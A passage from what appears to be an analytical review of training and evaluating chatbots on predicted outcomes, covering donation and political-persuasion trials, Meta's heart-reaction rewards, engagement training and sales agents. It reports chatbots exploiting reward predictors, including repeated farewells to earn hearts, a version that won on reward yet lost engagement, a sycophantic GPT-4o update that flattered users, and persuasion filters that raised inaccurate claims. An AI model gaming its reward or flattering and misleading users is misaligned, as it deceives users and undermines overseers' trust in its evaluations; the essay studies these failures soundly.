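When N is much larger than n, this reduces the number of real outcomes needed by a fraction of about r², the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. In the charity example, r is 0.6, so the predictions save about 36% of the tracing. A predictor as good as KDDI's 2026 donation model would save roughly 15%. A judge that ranks everything in reverse order can also help, because λ can be negative.

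Gao and colleagues developed the method for comparing machine-translation systems and tested it on six datasets. Because two systems can translate the same sentence, the relevant r is the correlation between differences in human scores and differences in automatic scores. A developer comparing two chatbots has to correct each chatbot's average separately, because a user can have a first conversation with only one of them.

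Each chatbot also needs a correction based on its own real outcomes. Suppose the charity tries a second chatbot with an average prediction of $0.42, and tracing 400 payments shows that this is 6 cents too high. The corrected average is $0.36, which is 4 cents above the first chatbot's, although the uncorrected predictions ranked the first chatbot higher. If the charity had reused the first chatbot's 18-cent correction, it would have estimated $0.24 and kept the first chatbot. But with similar standard deviations, the 4-cent difference is only 1.4 standard errors, and the charity would need to trace about 800 payments per chatbot for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors.

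#### Conditions and limits

The basic method requires the dialogues with recorded decisions to be a random sample of the same population as the others. If the charity traces only people who answer its emails, the correction applies only to them. The predictor must also be independent of the outcomes used to correct it, because a model makes smaller errors on its training data. When all the real outcomes are needed for training, the developer can use the cross-validation method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which measures each model's errors only on outcomes left out of its training.

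Very small samples are another problem. *No Free Lunch* (2025) examines the claim that the method with an adjustable λ never does worse than ignoring the predictions, and points out that it still relies heavily on the few real outcomes. If predictions and outcomes are jointly normal and N is effectively infinite, estimating λ from the same n outcomes changes the variance by a factor of

(1 − r²)(n − 2)/(n − 3).

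With 10 outcomes and r = 0.3, the factor is 1.04, so using the judge makes the estimate slightly worse. With 400 outcomes, the factor is 0.91. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*) work out when several such estimators improve precision in experiments on people, and provide software to divide a budget between human participants and predictions.

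Prediction-powered inference corrects the average score for one policy but not the individual scores, so a policy trained on those scores can still exploit the judge's errors. The outcome used for the correction also matters. Gao and colleagues correct automatic scores with human ratings, which is reasonable for translation, where human opinion is the standard. A fundraiser who did the same would get an unbiased estimate of what raters think of the chatbot, but would still have to trace payments to find out how much people gave.

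## Experiments with real people and recorded outcomes

An experiment with real people records the outcome directly, so it needs no correction for a judge's bias. The developer randomly assigns people to versions of a system that differ only in whether they use a predictor, then compares what the two groups do. The comparison does not use the predictor's scores, so a policy cannot look better by exploiting them. Researchers have run few such experiments, and most were small.

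### Finding restaurants in Cambridge

In an early example, *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) wanted to train a spoken dialogue system that helped people choose among about 150 restaurants. The system would learn from people whose goals it did not know. They counted a dialogue as successful if the system gave the user all the requested information about a restaurant that met the user's conditions. A program can check this automatically for a simulated user because it knows the simulated user's goal.

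Su and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated dialogues labelled as successes or failures. At each turn, the network received the probable type of user utterance, the system's estimate of what the user wanted, the system's action and the turn number. After training on 18,000 dialogues, it classified more than 93% of new simulated dialogues correctly. Its predictions were then used to reward a policy that talked to workers on Mechanical Turk. The policy received 20 points for a predicted success and lost one point per turn.

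For comparison, Su and colleagues trained other policies with a reward that used the workers' assigned tasks. They discarded dialogues in which the automatic check disagreed with the worker's opinion, so they needed about 850 dialogues to get 500 usable ones. The policies trained with the predictor could use all 500 of their dialogues.

Su and colleagues trained three policies with the predictor and three with knowledge of the task, then switched learning off and collected 100 more dialogues with each policy. Workers rated 89.5% of the dialogues as successful for the policies trained with the predictor and 84.9% for the others. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which supports the paper's conclusion that the predictor worked at least as well as knowing the task, but does not show that the predictor worked better.

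A predictor trained entirely on simulated users gave a useful reward with real ones. Persuasion is harder. The restaurant policy chose among only 20 actions, which fixed templates turned into words, so it could not learn flattering phrases that raised its score. The user also wanted the system to succeed, whereas someone being persuaded may prefer to keep the money. Finally, the outcome was not a decision but an opinion about the dialogue from someone paid to look for a restaurant.

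*Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) describes a similar experiment without a predictor. The researchers improved a policy on 200 dialogues with Mechanical Turk workers, again keeping only those in which the automatic check and the worker agreed. The success rate rose from 94.5% (104 of 110 test dialogues) to 98.2% (108 of 110), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

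### Chatbots that collected real donations

In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) tested several chatbots on the PersuasionForGood task. Each chatbot talked to 50 Mechanical Turk workers, and no worker took part twice. After the chat, each worker privately entered how much of their pay to donate. The donations were real and totaled $98.76 for Save the Children.

The starting point was a language model trained on the human dialogues. Shi and colleagues added a program that removed repetitive or inconsistent candidate replies, and then a classifier that chose among the rest. To train the classifier, one expert held ten conversations through the system and marked every acceptable reply among ten candidates at each turn, which took three hours. The last addition was reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for the original human reply, a medium reward for replies that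 used a persuasion strategy and the lowest for repetition or inconsistency. The results were:

| System | Average donation | Share who donated | Persuasiveness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | $0.33 | 50% | 2.33 |
| With removal of bad replies | $0.38 | 57% | 2.73 |
| With removal and expert-trained classifier | $0.62 | 72% | 2.72 |
| With both and reinforcement learning | $0.53 | 61% | 2.98 |

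The classifier estimated whether the expert would accept a reply, and none of these systems predicted donations. Even so, the chatbot that used this classifier without reinforcement learning raised the most money. An improvement in donations when a selector chooses the replies therefore doesn't prove that the selector can predict donations.

With 50 people per chatbot, the share who donated has a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points. The rise from 50% to 72% is about 2.3 standard errors of the difference, but the rise from 50% to 61% is only 1.1. Shi and colleagues also note that their full system did better than the human persuaders in PersuasionForGood, who got donations from 54% of the people they talked to. Workers were not randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in generosity.

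Workers rated the full system most persuasive, but it raised less in donations per person than the version without reinforcement learning. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, the worker gave the chatbot 5 out of 5 for persuasiveness but donated nothing.

Hong and colleagues' later donation test, with only 15 participants, was smaller still.

### How many people a donation trial needs

Suppose that a predictor helps a chatbot raise the donation rate from 54% to 57%. If donors give the same amounts as before, the charity gains about 2 cents per person. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two donation rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

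n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The constant is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here the calculation is

7.85 × (0.2484 + 0.2451) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300,

or about 8,600 people in total. This is more than eight times the number of dialogues in PersuasionForGood. Paying each person $2 would cost about $17,200 before any fees.

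The required number falls quickly as the effect grows:

| Donation rate rises from 54% to | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 55% | 38,900 |
| 57% | 4,300 |
| 60% | 1,070 |
| 64% | 380 |
| 80% | 48 |

A trial with 50 people per group, like that of Shi and colleagues, can therefore reliably detect only a very large improvement. Comparing average amounts instead of donation rates would make improvements harder to detect. With a standard deviation of 48 cents, detecting a gain of 2 cents takes about 9,000 people per group.

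Checking a predictor's estimate of the gain takes more people than detecting that a gain exists. With 4,300 people per group, a measured rise of 3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 5.1, so forecasts of 1 point and 5 points would both be consistent with the result. The result also applies only to the policy in the trial, so repeating the comparison at ten stages of training would take 86,000 people.

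### The political persuasion trial

Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect small effects. Their second study, which introduced the predictor, had 27,605 participants with recorded outcomes, and their third had 19,812. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and measured their opinions before and after the chat on three scales from 0 to 100. Each chat lasted two to ten turns. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic, such as cats or working from home.

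Recording each person's opinion beforehand makes such a trial much more precise. The published standard errors imply that final opinions had a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjusting for initial opinions. Detecting a gain of 2.3 points then takes about 700 people per group, and detecting a gain of 0.6 points takes more than 9,000.

#### The predictor and the random assignment

Hackenburg and colleagues trained the predictor, a version of GPT-4o, on the 56,283 conversations from the first study to predict the final persuasive effect. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict whether the user gave the latest message a "thumbs up", what the user would write next, and how the user would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. They do not report the predictor's accuracy on held-out conversations, so it cannot be compared with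 that of the KDDI donation predictor, which had an R² of 0.155.

In study 2, most participants talked to the open-weight model Llama 3.1, in either its 8-billion or its 405-billion-parameter version. They were randomly assigned to a model that used the predictor as a filter, one trained to imitate successful dialogues, one with both the filter and the training, or one with neither. Other participants talked to commercial models, with or without the filter. Study 3 used only commercial models and increased the number of candidates per turn from 12 to 20.

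The table gives each model's persuasive effect in percentage points, compared with the control group. It leaves out the versions trained by imitation.

| Model | Study | Without filter | With filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 2 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
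| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Across all the Llama versions, including those trained by imitation, the filter added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). It made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models, the filter changed the effect by −0.08 points in study 2 and +0.80 in study 3, for a weighted average of +0.63.

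The two commercial results do not clearly conflict. Study 2 had only about 2,000 people in each commercial group, and its confidence interval (−1.05 to 0.88) includes the result of study 3. The extra candidates in study 3 probably made little difference, since the expected gain from the best of 20 is only 15% larger than from the best of 12.

Dropouts do not explain the gains either. In study 3, 3.5% of people with the filter and 3.1% of those without it left before giving a final opinion. When Hackenburg and colleagues counted everyone who left as not having changed their opinion, the gain fell only from 0.80 to 0.74 points, and the gain on the Llama models fell from 2.32 to 2.22.

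#### Why the filter helped commercial models less

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, and support this by comparing how widely the predictor's scores vary among each model's candidates. But similar scores could mean either that the candidates are equally persuasive or that they differ in ways the predictor fails to detect.

Unfamiliar text is a less likely explanation. The training data included thousands of conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, yet the filter barely helped that model. In study 3, the larger gains were for models that were not in the predictor's training data. The differences between individual models are too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion.

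The experiment also restricted the filter's choices, because all of a chatbot's candidates followed the same randomly assigned strategy, such as storytelling or giving facts. Averaged over the studies, the most effective strategy was 3.8 points more persuasive than the least effective. A filter that could choose between strategies might therefore gain more, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

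#### What the trial reveals about the predictor

Random assignment shows that choosing replies with this predictor changed people's opinions more than sending an unselected reply. At least for the Llama models, the predictor must have contained some information about what causes opinions to change. If it had only identified receptive users, it would have ranked the candidate replies for each user no better than chance, and using it to choose among them would not have increased opinion change.

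But the trial's result is not enough to determine how accurate the predictor was. In the best-of-N formula, the gain depends on the predictor's correlation with the true effects multiplied by the standard deviation of those effects. If the 2.32 points accumulated evenly over seven turns, each turn added about 0.33 points. Dividing that by 1.63, the expected maximum for 12 candidates, gives a product of 0.20. The correlation could be 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1 point, or 0.4 if it is 0.5 points.

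Comparing the predicted gain with the measured gain would test the predictor more directly. If the scores are in percentage points, the predicted gain from each choice is the chosen candidate's score minus the candidates' average. The predicted gain for a whole conversation could be 6 points when the measured gain is 2.32. The predictor would still be useful as a filter, but its scores would greatly overstate the gain.

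The trial also does not establish that the predictor needed 56,283 labelled conversations, because no group received replies chosen in a simpler way, such as by an ordinary language model asked to pick the most persuasive one. Shi and colleagues' classifier succeeded with three hours of an expert's work, so a simpler method is a serious alternative.

Information about the user may have helped. About half the participants in each group talked to a system that had their initial opinion, their reasons for it and details such as age and politics. This information added 0.89 points on Llama models with the filter alone and 0.25 on models with neither the filter nor imitation training, though the difference could be due to chance.

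Choosing among 12 replies also optimizes much less strongly against the predictor than training a policy on its scores does, so the trial did not test whether those scores would remain accurate under reinforcement learning.

Another predictor in the same paper does have a held-out test. It predicted the average change in opinion from only the experimental settings, such as the model, the strategy and the type of training. Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, each made without using that conversation's own outcome. The measured effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. The settings therefore help predict which systems are more persuasive, but this predictor cannot be used to choose between two replies from the same system.

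#### Imitating successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues also used these outcomes in a simpler method, imitation. They fitted a model that predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and personal details. After excluding the weakest chatbots, they kept the quarter of conversations in which opinions had moved furthest beyond this prediction, and trained Llama to imitate 9,270 of them. This added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

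One likely reason is that a large change in opinion is only weak evidence that the conversation was good. If quality has a correlation of 0.1 with the unexplained part of the change, the quarter of conversations with the largest unexplained change would average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean in that change, but only 0.13 above the mean in quality. Most of the selected conversations would be ordinary ones with unusually receptive people. The predictor also learned from noisy outcomes, but it could compare successes with failures across the whole dataset.

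The test may also have hidden a small benefit of imitation training. The participant counts in the supplement indicate that only the models without imitation training received randomly assigned strategies, so the imitation-trained models may have had only the plain instruction to persuade. In study 2, the eight strategies were on average about half a point more persuasive than that instruction. This problem does not affect the filter's gain, since the gain was similar with and without imitation training.

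#### More claims and lower accuracy

With the filter, the Llama models made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only 0.35 of the filter's 2.32 points, so the predictor probably did more than choose the reply with the most factual claims.

The filter also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. A claim counted as accurate if a version of GPT-4o with web search scored it above 50 out of 100. On 198 messages, GPT-4o's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. On commercial models, where the filter helped less, the filter's effects on the number of claims and their accuracy were small and not statistically significant.

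Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to emphasise facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people are persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues had one group talk to a chatbot that was told to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. It was no more persuasive than a chatbot told to use facts, and may have been slightly less so. This suggests that a developer could penalise false claims without losing much persuasion. The test was limited, though, because the instruction reduced accuracy by only 2.5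 percentage points.

#### Opinions a month later

The follow-up in which 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month belongs to study 1, before the predictor existed. Study 1 also included people who read a single 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it. Their results show how misleading an immediate outcome can be:

| Format | Effect straight afterwards | Effect a month later |
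|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Single message | 6.05 | 3.00 |

The conversation's lead over the message shrank from 2.75 points to 0.17. The estimate is imprecise, but a direct comparison of the two formats also found that the lead shrank significantly. A predictor trained on immediate opinions would correctly rank the conversation above the message, but it would not predict that their effects were nearly the same a month later.

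Hackenburg and colleagues report no such follow-up for the filter. About 0.9 of its extra 2.32 points will remain after a month if they fade at the same rate as the whole effect of a conversation, but almost none will remain if they fade at the same rate as the conversation's advantage over a single message.

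## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots can compare two versions on far more people than researchers can afford to recruit. Some have used such comparisons to check a predictor before and after training a policy on it. However, the outcomes they can measure quickly are small actions, such as leaving a heart emoji or sending another message. Companies often only infer whether these actions lead to anything lasting.

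### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted to predict a reaction that was clearly positive, frequent enough to learn from and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared the hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down that people left on their first day with Meta AI, then checked who was still active 8 to 14 days later. Their regression adjusted for other first-day behaviour, such as the number of prompts. Users whose share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

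These are correlations across users, and people who leave hearts may be enthusiasts who would have stayed anyway, so the claim that hearts are a good proxy for satisfaction is an inference.

Even if hearts caused people to stay, the effect would be tiny. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of replies, so the ten-percentage-point increase associated with 8% higher odds of staying is a hundred times the usual rate. The strongest version in Meta's later live test raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points. At 8% per ten points, that would raise the odds of staying by 0.02%, or keep about one extra user in 22,000 if 30% normally stay. An increase in hearts can matter much only if it is a sign of a larger improvement in the chatbot.

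### Correcting scores for the raised base rate

In the training data for P[Love], the predictor of Han and colleagues, 10% of replies had a heart, compared with 0.1% in normal use. This multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111, so the raw scores are far too high. If s is the raw score and p the real probability, the correction is

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × (0.001/0.999)/(0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.009 × s/(1 − s).

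The formula assumes that the predictor is calibrated on its training data and that only the presence of a heart affected which replies were sampled. It gives the following values:

| Raw score | Corrected probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

A thousand replies that each score 0.5 should therefore get about 9 hearts, although their raw scores add up to 500. Dividing the total by a constant would not fix this, because the correction shrinks low scores much more than high ones. Suppose one chatbot scores 0.5 on every reply, and another scores 0.9 on half its replies and 0.05 on the rest. The first has the higher average raw score (0.50 against 0.475), but after correction the second should get hearts on about four times as many of its replies (3.8% against 0.9%).

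Raw scores have to be corrected before they are averaged. Meta's baseline model had an average raw score of 0.0221 on a fixed set of prompts, while its live rate of heart reactions was about 0.1%. Applying the correction formula to that average gives 0.02%, about a fifth of the live rate, though part of the gap may come from differences between the prompts and live traffic.

Each reply in a conversation can receive its own heart, so adding the corrected scores over the replies gives an expected number of hearts, whereas a sum of donation predictions over turns is not an expected number of donations.

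Ranking replies needs no correction. On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, P[Love] had a ranking accuracy of 85%.

### Agreement over ten model versions

To test whether P[Love] could compare chatbots, Han and colleagues averaged its scores for ten model versions over the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart rate each version had produced in a live test. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation.

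This is a better test than accuracy on individual replies. Every version answered the same prompts, so P[Love] could not score well just by recognising cheerful users. The scores and the heart rates also came from separate data, so a live test that happened to have more friendly users could not raise both.

Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts, so the correlation may not hold for a version trained that way. Suppose P[Love] overestimates how often users heart a goodbye. If all ten versions say goodbye equally often, the error adds about the same amount to each version's average, and the correlation stays high. But training a new version on P[Love] would reward it for saying goodbye more often, and its average would then be higher than its heart rate justifies.

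Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would reduce hearts. This should work for versions like the original ten. A version trained to raise the score will nearly always pass, so passing is weak evidence that it won't reduce hearts.

### The live test of heart rewards

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, varying only the weight on P[Love]. They randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each. Only the rates of heart reactions in the table come from live users; the scores and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts.

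| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The published confidence intervals correspond to gains of 1% to 19% at the lower weight and 19% to 37% at the higher one. These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one person can send many. The gain at the lower weight might therefore be due to chance, but the gain at the higher weight almost certainly isn't.

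P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, so at these weights the predictor still correctly predicted the direction and rough size of the change. The bigger problem was how the chatbot earned hearts, which users often leave as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. In one example, the lower-weight version answered a greeting with a farewell, and the higher-weight version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

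Goodbyes can account for little of the 28% gain. The share of replies with a "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, so even if each extra "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the heart rate would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found both by reading replies and by using a sentiment classifier. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

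Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because preference-model scores have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula converts score differences into probabilities, which are clearer. If every pair of replies differed by the average amount, a drop of 0.25 would mean that the helpfulness model gives the baseline's reply about a 56% chance of being preferred. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the heart reward did little to favor accurate replies.

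Han and colleagues do not report how many users of each version stayed. They propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving.

### Checking a proxy against many experiments

Meta could test whether hearts are a good proxy for retention by comparing experiments instead of users, to see whether the versions that gained hearts also kept more people. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) compared experiments in this way, using 307 live tests of a recommendation system. Each test measured effects on several short-term metrics and on the long-term outcome.

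They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + v/V).

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, V is the variance of the true proxy effects across experiments, and v is the variance of the measurement noise. A proxy can therefore fail because its true effects correlate poorly with those on the outcome or because its measurements are too noisy.

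The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose retention after a week has r = 0.8 but v/V = 3, while the number of messages has r = 0.5 and v/V = 0.2. Their qualities are 0.40 and 0.46, so the number of messages is the better proxy. With ten times as many users, v falls to a tenth of its value and the qualities become 0.70 and 0.50, so retention after a week is better.

In the real data, the best single metric had a quality of 0.26 and the best combination of metrics 0.30. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, the chance that a proxy moves in the same direction as the outcome is

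1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π,

or about 60% for the best combination. That is only a little better than guessing, although many of these experiments may have had almost no effect to detect.

#### Shared noise

A simple correlation between measured effects can make a proxy look much better than it is. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in one group, that group will have both more messages and higher retention, even if the two versions are identical. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated experiments in which the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2. The noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the measured effects have a correlation of

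(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.53.

They remove the noise with a statistical model. A simpler method is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance imbalances differ. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, lists this among several methods.

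#### When past agreement breaks down

Workshop participants generally agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. As evidence, Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, in which two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data in 95% of cases.

Exceptions are more common for changes to content quality. Facebook reduced the role of quality signals, including one against clickbait, in the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, viewing was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had passed that of the comparison group. A chatbot trained to flatter could likewise get more hearts at first but have fewer users later.

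A proxy also tends to work only for the kind of experiment on which it was checked. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, which might not raise day-60 activity. Training a chatbot on predicted hearts similarly differs from the changes that Meta had tested before.

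Past experiments may also be a biased sample, because companies usually stop a test early if the results are clearly bad. The participants concluded that a company can't validate a proxy without running some long experiments.

### Rewards for engagement

In 2023, Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research used predicted engagement to choose among a chatbot's candidate replies, and measured both conversation length, a short-term outcome, and retention, a longer-term one. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this filter made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30% for a chatbot built on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Even if only 2% of users normally stay, a 30% rise in retention is about three standard errors in groups of that size.

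The retention result is more convincing than the result for conversation length. One of Chai's labels counted a reply as engaging if the user sent enough messages after it, so the predictor had been trained on something close to conversation length. Neither result shows that users benefited, since people may also return to a chatbot out of habit or loneliness.

#### A version that won on reward and lost on engagement

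Meta later published a much longer record of engagement training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices. After the public launch, Meta tested eight versions live for seven days each. Seven increased both how often people used the characters and how much active users interacted with them.

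Version 12 was the exception. Use by active users fell by 2.9% and the frequency of use was almost unchanged (+0.05%), even though the preference model rated its replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, compared with 50% to 65% for the successful versions. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, it rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time.

Nie and colleagues infer that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now try to keep the win rate below 65% and treat a wide gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. They followed this rule for the three later versions, and engagement rose again. Their explanation is plausible, but only one failure supports the exact threshold.

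Nie and colleagues also tried predicting whether the user would give a heart, give a thumbs up, or continue within ten minutes. They judged such models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often skip the thumbs up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a predictor learns to score long answers higher than useful questions. Many users give it at the end of a chat, so the predictor also learns to give high scores to flattery and farewells. The predictors also relied too much on how satisfied the user had sounded before the latest reply.

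This conclusion is more cautious than that of Han and colleagues, who trained a policy directly on hearts. Nie and colleagues use the predictions only to help choose which replies to add to the training data.

Some odd behaviour has causes other than the reward model, so correcting the model would not prevent it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour emojis. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

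### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A live test can also miss the problem if it measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

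The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and a small live test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

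OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It published no figures and no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

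The live test was not an independent check on the reward, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of the reward and also among the test's main measures. If users like flattery, a more flattering chatbot gets more thumbs up in both training and the test, even if the reward model predicts the ratings perfectly.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when live tests look good.

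### Sales and service systems in 2026

Companies that sell something can compare conversion rates, the share of people who buy or sign up. Three reports from 2026 do this, but none tests a policy trained to increase predicted purchases.

In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a sales and customer-service chatbot for ByteDance. A language model judged whether its replies were natural, relevant and consistent with the customer's records, and other rewards checked facts and calculations. In 14-day live tests, conversions in sales conversations rose by 16.5% overall and by 30.1% among the people reached. This result, like the donation trial by Shi and colleagues, shows that a system can raise the real outcome without predicting it. Li and colleagues did not compare their rewards with a reward for predicted conversion, so either could be better.

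#### Learning from turns that came before progress

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training used 190,000 pairs of sales replies from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Matching the conversations makes the comparison fairer, but the customer who made progress may still have been keener to buy from the start.

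In a test on 100 websites, Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, human staff, an agent based on GPT-5.2 or no agent. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9). Among visitors who wrote to an agent, conversions were 21.6% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Tannenbaum also reports that Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than GPT-5.2 across all visitors. The two agents looked identical until a visitor wrote a message, and only 8% did, so the whole difference must come from them. Under the study's planning assumptions, these visitors make up about 29% of buyers. A 21.6% rise among them would then add only about 6% to total sales, unless they also placed much larger orders. The results also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned roughly 6% less than no agent,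 a comparison the paper does not report.

Tannenbaum is the founder of the company that sells Javo and the paper's only author, and no outside statistician reviewed the study. The paper also appeared before the 30-day period for counting refunds had ended. Even if the results are right, they can't be attributed to the preference pairs, because Javo and GPT-5.2 differ in all of their training.

#### Retraining on actual purchases

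*SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system at the carmaker Li Auto that uses customer data and sales transcripts to rank potential buyers. The ranking tells sales staff whom to contact first, but the system does not choose what they say. After each 30-day period, developers retrain it on recorded conversions, with a larger reward for fast conversions and for buyers it had ranked highly. In a 160-day live test in two provinces, conversions rose by 4.7% and 8.7%.

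Recorded conversions remove the risk of rewarding a false prediction, but Zhang warns that they reflect the staff's effort as well as the customer's intentions. Suppose every potential buyer has a 1% chance of buying without a call and a 2% chance with one. If staff call only the people at the top of the list, those people will buy twice as often as the rest, even if the ranking was random. Retraining on these results would teach the system to repeat that ranking. The developer could detect this by having staff also call a random sample of low-ranked people and checking whether they buy less often than the high-ranked people who were called.
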